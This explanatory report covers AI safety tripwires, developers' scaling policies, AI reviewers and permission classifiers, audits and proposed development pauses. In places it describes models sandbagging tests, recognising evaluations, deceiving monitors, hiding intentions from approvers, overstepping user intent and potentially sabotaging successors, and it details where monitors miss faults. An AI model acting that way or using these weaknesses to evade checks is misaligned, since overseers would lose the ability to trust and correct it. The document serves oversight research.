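Limits on volume or spending can't prevent some disasters, such as an agent publishing a password, which takes one short message and costs nothing. To prevent that, the company has to keep the password out of the agent's reach or require a person's approval before the agent posts anything in public. If agents rarely need that approval, reviewers will have more time to read each request.

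## What should a tripwire measure, and how early must it trip?

Some precautions are too expensive to keep in place all the time. An AI developer will not halt training every month in case a new model turns out to be dangerous, but it might promise to halt if a test shows that a model has a particular dangerous ability. Such a promise is a tripwire, and AI developers have built much of their safety policy around such promises.

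### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire needs a measurement, a threshold, a response, and a person or system bound to carry it out. In the online shop's rule, the measurement is the shop's losses, the threshold is €10,000, and the response is to suspend sales, which the shop's software does without asking anyone.

Knight Capital measured its account against a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit triggered no response. Citigroup's soft warnings appeared when they should have, but nobody was required to act on them, so the trader could dismiss all 646.

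The American market-wide circuit breaker has all four parts, and its measurement is unusually good. The S&P 500 is public and updated continuously, and faking a 7% fall would require pushing down the share prices of hundreds of large companies at once, which would be extremely expensive. The index also directly measures the fall in prices that the halt is meant to interrupt.

A test of an AI model's abilities is a much poorer signal. Such tests take days or weeks, so developers run them only occasionally. Developers also often keep the details private. A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason in writing before answering. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A model could also underperform deliberately,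 just by giving wrong answers.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's assessment of its own models, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models now do too well on them for the scores to reveal much.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI research. The table summarises OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

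| Developer | Threshold | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress | Stronger security, fuller logs of AI development, and risk reports with outside review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Tighter security | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
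| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies |

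Anthropic defines a doubled pace as making progress in one year that would otherwise have taken two. If more computing power and better methods together multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a normal year, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace, since twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress.

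The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. People can disagree about each of these judgements. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from well below two to well above it, so even an 11-week investigation could not settle whether the company had reached the threshold.

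Anthropic wrote in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already had. (She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version.) There would be no such disagreement about whether the S&P 500 had fallen 7%.

OpenAI's fivefold threshold is much further away if its progress has sped up about as much as Anthropic's. OpenAI calls the threshold a lagging indicator, and the faster pace must last several months before it counts. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress, so OpenAI would stop only after much of the acceleration it was worried about had happened. The other sign of a Critical model, a superhuman research agent, could appear earlier but is harder to define.

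Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not by itself require the company to stop anything. If the company also heavily redacts its public risk report, it must get an outside review, and it asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic's case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are risky anyway.

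At least 200 employees can read the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy. But the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, helps decide both whether the tripwire has been tripped and how to respond. European trading firms, by contrast, are not allowed to leave supervision of an algorithm to the trader who profits from it.

### If-then commitments

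Developers adopted policies like these before the policies had a common name. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. A year later, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, set out the general form: if an AI model has capability X, then precautions Y must be in place. In a December paper on which capabilities might serve as tripwires, Karnofsky (2024) specified that the developer delays deployment if necessary.

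People who disagreed about when dangerous models would arrive could agree on such a commitment. Those who expected them next year would get a promise of precautions, and those who thought they were decades away could make that promise without giving up much. Developers would not have to slow down for a danger that had not yet appeared.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the relevant threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were in place.

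On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set the threshold. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

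Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also argued that nobody could yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which precautions would then be enough.

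Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it may never apply in a close race. Otherwise, Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it has no duty to do so, as it would under a tripwire.

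The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can do more to raise industry standards if it stays at the frontier.

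Flexibility is valuable when a threshold turns out to be badly chosen, and Anthropic had reason to think its old one was. But people set tripwires in advance because they expect to be under pressure when one trips, which is also when flexibility is most tempting. Anthropic's argument about competitors is stronger. When one exchange halts trading, orders move to the others, and a pause at one developer could similarly send customers and researchers elsewhere. That is a good reason to want a rule that covers every developer, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop its own commitment before any competitor had forced it to choose.

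*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI system behaving in ways that look deceptive or pretending to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since met or nearly met those conditions, so developers should pause now, as they would have promised to. People in 2020 may well have known too little about such behaviour to write good conditions, but a developer that can always use this as a reason to continue is not really committed to pausing.

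### How early must it trip?

A tripwire has to trip early enough for the response to finish before the danger arrives. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every D months, and the response takes R months. During the response the measure doubles R/D times, so the tripwire must sit at

trip level = danger level × 2^(−R/D).

With Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months, a tripwire that leaves three months to respond must trip at 2^(−3/3.6), or about 56%, of the danger level. One that leaves six months must trip at about 31%. If models became dangerous at a time horizon of 200 hours, these tripwires would be at 112 and 63 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, the percentages would have been 74% and 55%, so a tripwire that left enough time a few years ago may now be much too late.

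The calculation assumes that somebody notices as soon as a model's ability crosses the threshold. But developers test only at intervals, and in the worst case the model crosses the threshold just after a test. The time until the next test then has to be added to R.

| Time needed to respond | Continuous measurement | A test every 3 months | A test every 6 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 82% | 46% | 26% |
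| 3 months | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| 6 months | 31% | 18% | 10% |

In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 3.2 in six months, compared with 1.8 in three. The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. It also requires an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

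*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most of the relevant safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A 24-month response would require a tripwire at 1% of the danger level, which is too low to be useful. Developers therefore have to prepare the response before the tripwire trips, so that R covers only the work that remains. Stock exchanges, for example, spent years agreeing on the rules for circuit breakers, and their computers now stop trading almost immediately.

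Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds, drawn from a workshop of 20 experts, but call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". A developer would reach the first when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than losing half its engineers and researchers. It would reach the second when agents could develop catastrophic abilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little computing power and help from only a few people. Both thresholds are deadlines for preparation, which is probably the best use for thresholds that nobody can measure precisely.

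### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes a steady doubling time, but automated AI research could shorten it. If D fell to 2.4 months, a three-month response would have to start at 42% instead of 56%. Developers might also hurry to finish a model before it reaches the threshold, as traders may rush to sell before a trading halt.

Ability also grows in jumps, because models arrive one at a time. If each new model has twice the time horizon of the last, one could reach 55% of the danger level, just below the tripwire for a three-month response, and the next would reach 110%. To avoid this, a developer would have to predict what the next model could do before training it. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in scale between a tested model and a dangerous one, but the company reported in 2024 that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. Anthropic's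 *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in ability as a limitation of its assessment.

Measurement error also reduces the margin. If a model's true time horizon could be twice METR's estimate, the tripwire that allows three months to respond should trip when the estimate reaches 28% of the danger level.

The largest gap is that nobody knows what level is dangerous. Time horizon alone probably doesn't determine it, because the risk also depends on what the model tries to do, which systems it can reach and whether anyone would notice. An agent with a ten-hour horizon and access to a bank's payments could do more damage than one with a 50-hour horizon on a computer with no network connection.

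Time horizons also measure coding ability much better than judgement. In METR's newer tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Success at long coding tasks could therefore set off the tripwire while models still lacked the judgement to run a research programme. A model could also acquire a dangerous skill, such as deceiving its monitors, without its time horizon changing much.

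A long time horizon is still a good reason to look more closely, though by itself it would be a poor reason to stop all development. A short time horizon doesn't mean that less care is needed.

### False alarms

A tripwire set well below the danger level will usually trip while nothing is visibly wrong. People may then start to see it as a nuisance, especially if the danger is rare.

Suppose a company monitors a million agent sessions, of which 100 involve serious misbehaviour. Its monitor catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all.

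A second check on the flagged sessions would remove most of the false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also keeps 99% of the real alarms and wrongly passes 1% of the false ones, it leaves 98 real alarms and about 100 false ones. If the same things fool both checks, most of the false alarms could remain.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after finding that it had missed one of the four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Reading those at one minute each would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them in the second stage. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

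The response should depend on how reliable the alarm is. A company can tolerate thousands of false alarms if each one leads only to a second check, but very few if each one stops research for a month. It could therefore use a sensitive alarm to start an investigation and require stronger evidence for a halt. The investigation takes time, though, so that time has to count towards R.

A developer tests too few models each year to learn how often a threshold for whole models raises a false alarm. SEC staff could look back at half a century of share prices to see how often a 4.5% fall had been an emergency. AI developers have no such history, so they will have to defend the first halt without knowing how many false alarms to expect.

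### METR's review of the risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". On 20 October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

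They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the same methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That doubt matters more than the rating, because if a measurement would come out "low" whether or not the risk was high, no threshold based on it can work, however early it trips. And if the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, the rating becomes less reassuring as they improve.

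Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced five days earlier that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's, which should let future reviews examine more than what the company chooses to write down.

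METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different risk. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It asked for more leading indicators, which would show a change coming and give a tripwire the lead time it needs.

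Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the problem extends well beyond Anthropic. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it. Until they do, a threshold for misalignment would mostly reflect the assessor's opinion.

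### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better during the test. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Measurements on the road had exposed the difference. An AI model can do this without being programmed to, because it can learn during training what tests look like.

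To detect evaluation awareness, Anthropic has an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examine each transcript of an automated behaviour test. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

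These figures don't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they are being tested, and a model could recognise a test and still comply.

How far a tripwire underestimates misbehaviour depends on how many tests the model recognises, and which ones. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of tests at random, the measured rate is 0.57%, and a somewhat lower threshold would allow for the error. But the most dangerous scenarios may be the easiest to recognise, because testers have to invent them. If the model recognised all of those, the measured rate in them would be zero and no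 threshold would help.

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic and by comparing a model's behaviour when it does and doesn't recognise a test. They can also measure ordinary work, much as investigators measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration did this by examining how quickly the company's models had improved, which would be hard for a single model to fake.

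## Can machines do the reviewing that people cannot?

At trading firms, computers rather than people check every order against limits on price, size and credit, and reject any that break them. People set the limits, investigate alerts and decide when to restart an algorithm after a shutdown.

The computers' part of this work requires no judgement. They check whether an order exceeds a customer's remaining credit, and anyone who knows the limit can predict the answer. Choosing the limits does require judgement, as Citigroup's lack of a limit on whole baskets showed.

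Fixed tests catch some faults in code, but no list of rules can determine whether a change is correct or whether a user would have wanted a command to run. AI developers therefore use other AI models to make these judgements. A model can review every change without getting tired. But nobody can predict exactly what it will approve, and an agent may be able to persuade it to make a bad decision.

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's permission, combines both kinds of check. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit its own project freely. A classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, judges most other actions, including shell commands. According to Anthropic, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to check with the user.

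This resembles the arrangement in markets, except that markets use fixed limits, and people who know a fixed limit also know what it will let through. They can find out what an AI reviewer lets through only by checking some of what it approved, because a wrong approval raises no alert.

### How many bugs does an AI reviewer catch?

Claude reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. That is useful, since people had missed all of these bugs, but about two-thirds would still have reached users. The result also doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how much extra work the reviewer would have caused.

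False alarms matter because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI therefore built a reviewer that catches somewhat fewer bugs but is more often right. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

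These figures come from everyday use, not a controlled study, and they don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. In a separate test on bugs people had already found, the reviewer caught a smaller share of those in AI-written code than in human-written code. The reviewer used the same underlying model that had written the AI-written code.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a November experiment that measured more directly how often AI reviewers miss errors. Three Claude models reviewed 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could read the whole project and run their own tests, yet they accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and how much effort its settings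 allowed. They wrongly rejected between two and seven of the 35 correct changes.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected two of the 35 correct ones, at a cost of 12 cents per review. If a sixth of incoming changes were wrong, using it would reduce the share of accepted changes that are wrong from about 17% to 9%.

The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. These were also unusually hard cases, because the first tests had already filtered out the obvious failures. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool with an AI reviewer, though their results don't make such tools look good.

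AI reviewers can also skim. At low effort, Opus skipped its written reasoning in 18 of 90 reviews, and it approved the change every time. A company that lowers the effort setting to save money may therefore get the same hasty approvals it used AI reviewers to avoid.

### Letting an AI approve an agent's actions

Auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, compared with 13.6% for the paid testers. Its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

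Anthropic compared people with the classifier but did not test them working together, though the overlap between their mistakes gives some idea of what would happen. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers had blocked six of those. If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89% to 89.6%. People might pay more attention if they had to judge fewer commands, or less if they knew a machine had already checked them.

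Auto mode did worse on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic could have caught more dangerous actions if it had been willing to block more harmless ones. The classifier's quick first stage missed 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one blocks, reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

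OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, and a second AI agent reviews requests to act outside it. Of a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer method for four of these and asks the user about three, so the user makes three decisions instead of 720.

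A user can overrule a refusal, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse it again.

Both companies tested their own products. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently, using tasks that deliberately left unclear what the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the agent's actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. But even among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of those that went too far.

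| Product and test | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, commands shown to paid testers | 11% | Not given |
| Claude Code, real cases of overstepping | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex, invented cases of overstepping | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Codex, hidden instructions from an attacker | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, deliberately vague tasks | 81% (70% of those checked) | 32% of those checked |

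The percentages differ so much mainly because the tests differ. An approver can easily spot a command that sends passwords to a stranger, but it can't reliably work out what a vague instruction permits. Anthropic has improved auto mode since Ji and colleagues tested it, so it might now do better on their tasks. Still, the low miss rates don't apply to vague instructions, which people often give.

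### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Some AI approvers fail because they lack usable evidence, just as people do. The command "make clean" can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on how a file in the project defines it. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested five approvers that judge an agent's actions from text alone. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of 682 tasks with no approver, and still did so in 14.8% to 18.8% with these approvers.

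The researchers then built Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to make. An AI approver reads a short report of these effects. If it approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 6.7% of tasks.

A second test shows that the approver became more accurate, not just stricter. Each dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without the report, the approver blocked 62% of the harmless twins. With it, the approver blocked 1% of them and 84% of the dangerous commands.

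Caper can't take back a message that has left the computer, so it blocks network access during the trial run. A malicious program could also behave well during the trial and do its damage later. The tests didn't include an attacker who tried this.

### When two reviewers miss the same faults

If one AI reviewer misses 10% of faults, adding a second seems an obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on which faults the second one misses:

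share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

Suppose the first of two reviewers misses 100 of 1,000 faults. If the second also misses 10% of faults, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those 100, and 1% of all faults get past both. If it misses the same 100 faults, 10% still get through. If it misses half of them, 5% get through. Each reviewer misses 10% of faults in all three cases, so a company can't work out the combined rate without testing both on the same faults.

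*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI models' mistakes are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Better AI reviewers will miss fewer faults, but adding a second one may then help less than its own error rate suggests, because the two tend to miss the same faults.

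Asking for another opinion only when the first reviewer is unsure doesn't solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges of a different type repeated nearly all of one AI judge's confident errors.

A model may also be too lenient with its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as safer when it appears to be their own. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve a code change it had made after reading an attacker's hidden instructions. But models can find many of their own mistakes when asked to look. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws and recognised 70 as vulnerable.

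Using a different model as the second reviewer helps in some cases. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

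*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewer's ability clearly mattered. The experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer, without running any code, then submitted either that solution or a corrected version.

| Writer | Solved without review | Solved after review by Claude | Solved after review by GPT-5.5 |
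|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's solutions, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's solutions worse by breaking working programs. Claude alone did slightly better than the best mixed pair, at about half the cost. A reviewer would probably have done less damage if it could only comment, or if its changes had to pass tests before being accepted.

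A company should therefore choose a second reviewer for its ability to catch faults that the first one misses. The best choice may be ordinary tests or fixed limits rather than an AI model. They fail for different reasons than models do, so they are useful even where a model is more accurate overall.

### Teams of agents that check less

Adding reviewers can also make each one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model.

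In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models tested, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from how its model behaves alone or how a team did on another task.

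Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Each programmer worked on its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix the problem when they did notice. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the single agents' advantage. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

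Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and giving them a group chat did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams' results on the sepsis task back to the level of single agents.

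However, the safety lead was another copy of the same model, so it could restore only the care a single agent would have taken. It could not catch faults that the model doesn't recognise. The study also covered only Claude models, and another Claude model read the transcripts to judge which agents had tested, noticed or fixed something.

### Random audits by people

People can't check everything an AI reviewer approves, but they can check a random sample. If a share p of approved changes contain a fault, the chance that a sample of n changes includes at least one is

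1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of changes are faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 300 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. So if careful engineers check 300 changes and find nothing wrong, the company can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%.

The number of checks needed depends on the fault rate, and hardly at all on how much code the company produces. At two hours per change, 300 checks take 600 hours, which a large company can manage however much code its agents write. A random sample also includes changes that every AI reviewer was confident about, so it can reveal kinds of fault that they all miss.

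Rare faults need much larger samples.

| Share of changes with a fault | Chance that 300 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 20 | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

At two hours each, the checks in the last row would take one engineer about 30 years.

A random audit estimates how common faults are but leaves most of them in place. If 40,000 approved changes include 400 faulty ones, a sample of 300 will contain about three. Missing the rest may be acceptable if each fault is minor. But if a single change could leak every customer's data, the sample has less than a 1% chance of including it. A company should have people check every change to its most sensitive systems and use random samples for the rest.

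The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding at least one fault among 300 changes falls from 95% to 78%, and she must check twice as many changes to bring it back to 95%. If an agent has deliberately disguised a fault as ordinary code, she may have almost no chance of recognising it, and a larger sample won't help much. Choosing the sample after the agent has finished keeps the agent from behaving well only when it expects an audit, but doesn't make a disguised fault easier to see.

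AI approvers have the same weakness. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model can make a harmful request look harmless. They recommend monitoring the model's written reasoning as well. That works only if the model reasons honestly in writing, and unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly did not always do so.

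## What would a mandatory pause in AI development achieve?

Checking an AI model properly takes weeks, and its developer may start using it to build the next one before the checks are finished. A mandatory pause would make the developer wait. The best-known proposal is a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to improve later ones.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess the risks of their frontier models, submit the models to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next.

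The limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes this passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) and calls the idea promising, but would like a longer wait.

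Amodei does not want to ban AI from AI research, where companies have used models for years in routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He thinks the danger lies in full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors and no human takes part or understands the result. His proposed waiting period would draw a line somewhere between routine use and full self-improvement. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

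Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. It has also delayed pre-training (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

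Research continues with older models during the 14-day wait, which holds back a finished model, and with the current model during the training delay, which holds back the next one.

### Four options for slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

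The letter left open what pacing would involve. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four suggestions. In November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what the word meant in practice, and that opponents therefore attacked plans that supporters did not have.

| Option | Rule | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Nobody may improve frontier models. For example, companies might have to use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies can prepare data beforehand, and people can still find ways to run models more efficiently |
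| Fixed shares of computing power | At least 70% goes to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% | It slows progress most while models are still fairly weak |
| Nine-month lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on assessed risk | Each company must keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, say, 1% a month | It depends on the assessors' judgement |

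The group would start with the simplest option, either the fixed shares or the lag, and work towards the more difficult ones. Companies would have to publish their safety research because a regulator could hardly tell it apart from research that makes models more capable. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its products would then pay for the computing while its competitors got the results free.

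With the nine-month lag, the public would usually get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, the reverse of the present order. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training.

Under a cap of 1% a month, three companies each running the maximum risk would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project concedes that 1% a month is enormously high, and contrasts it with aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose 1% because its example assumes a 75% risk at full speed. In August the group considered a cap on assessed risk the ideal system if regulators had time to prepare, but by December Lifland was arguing against starting with one.

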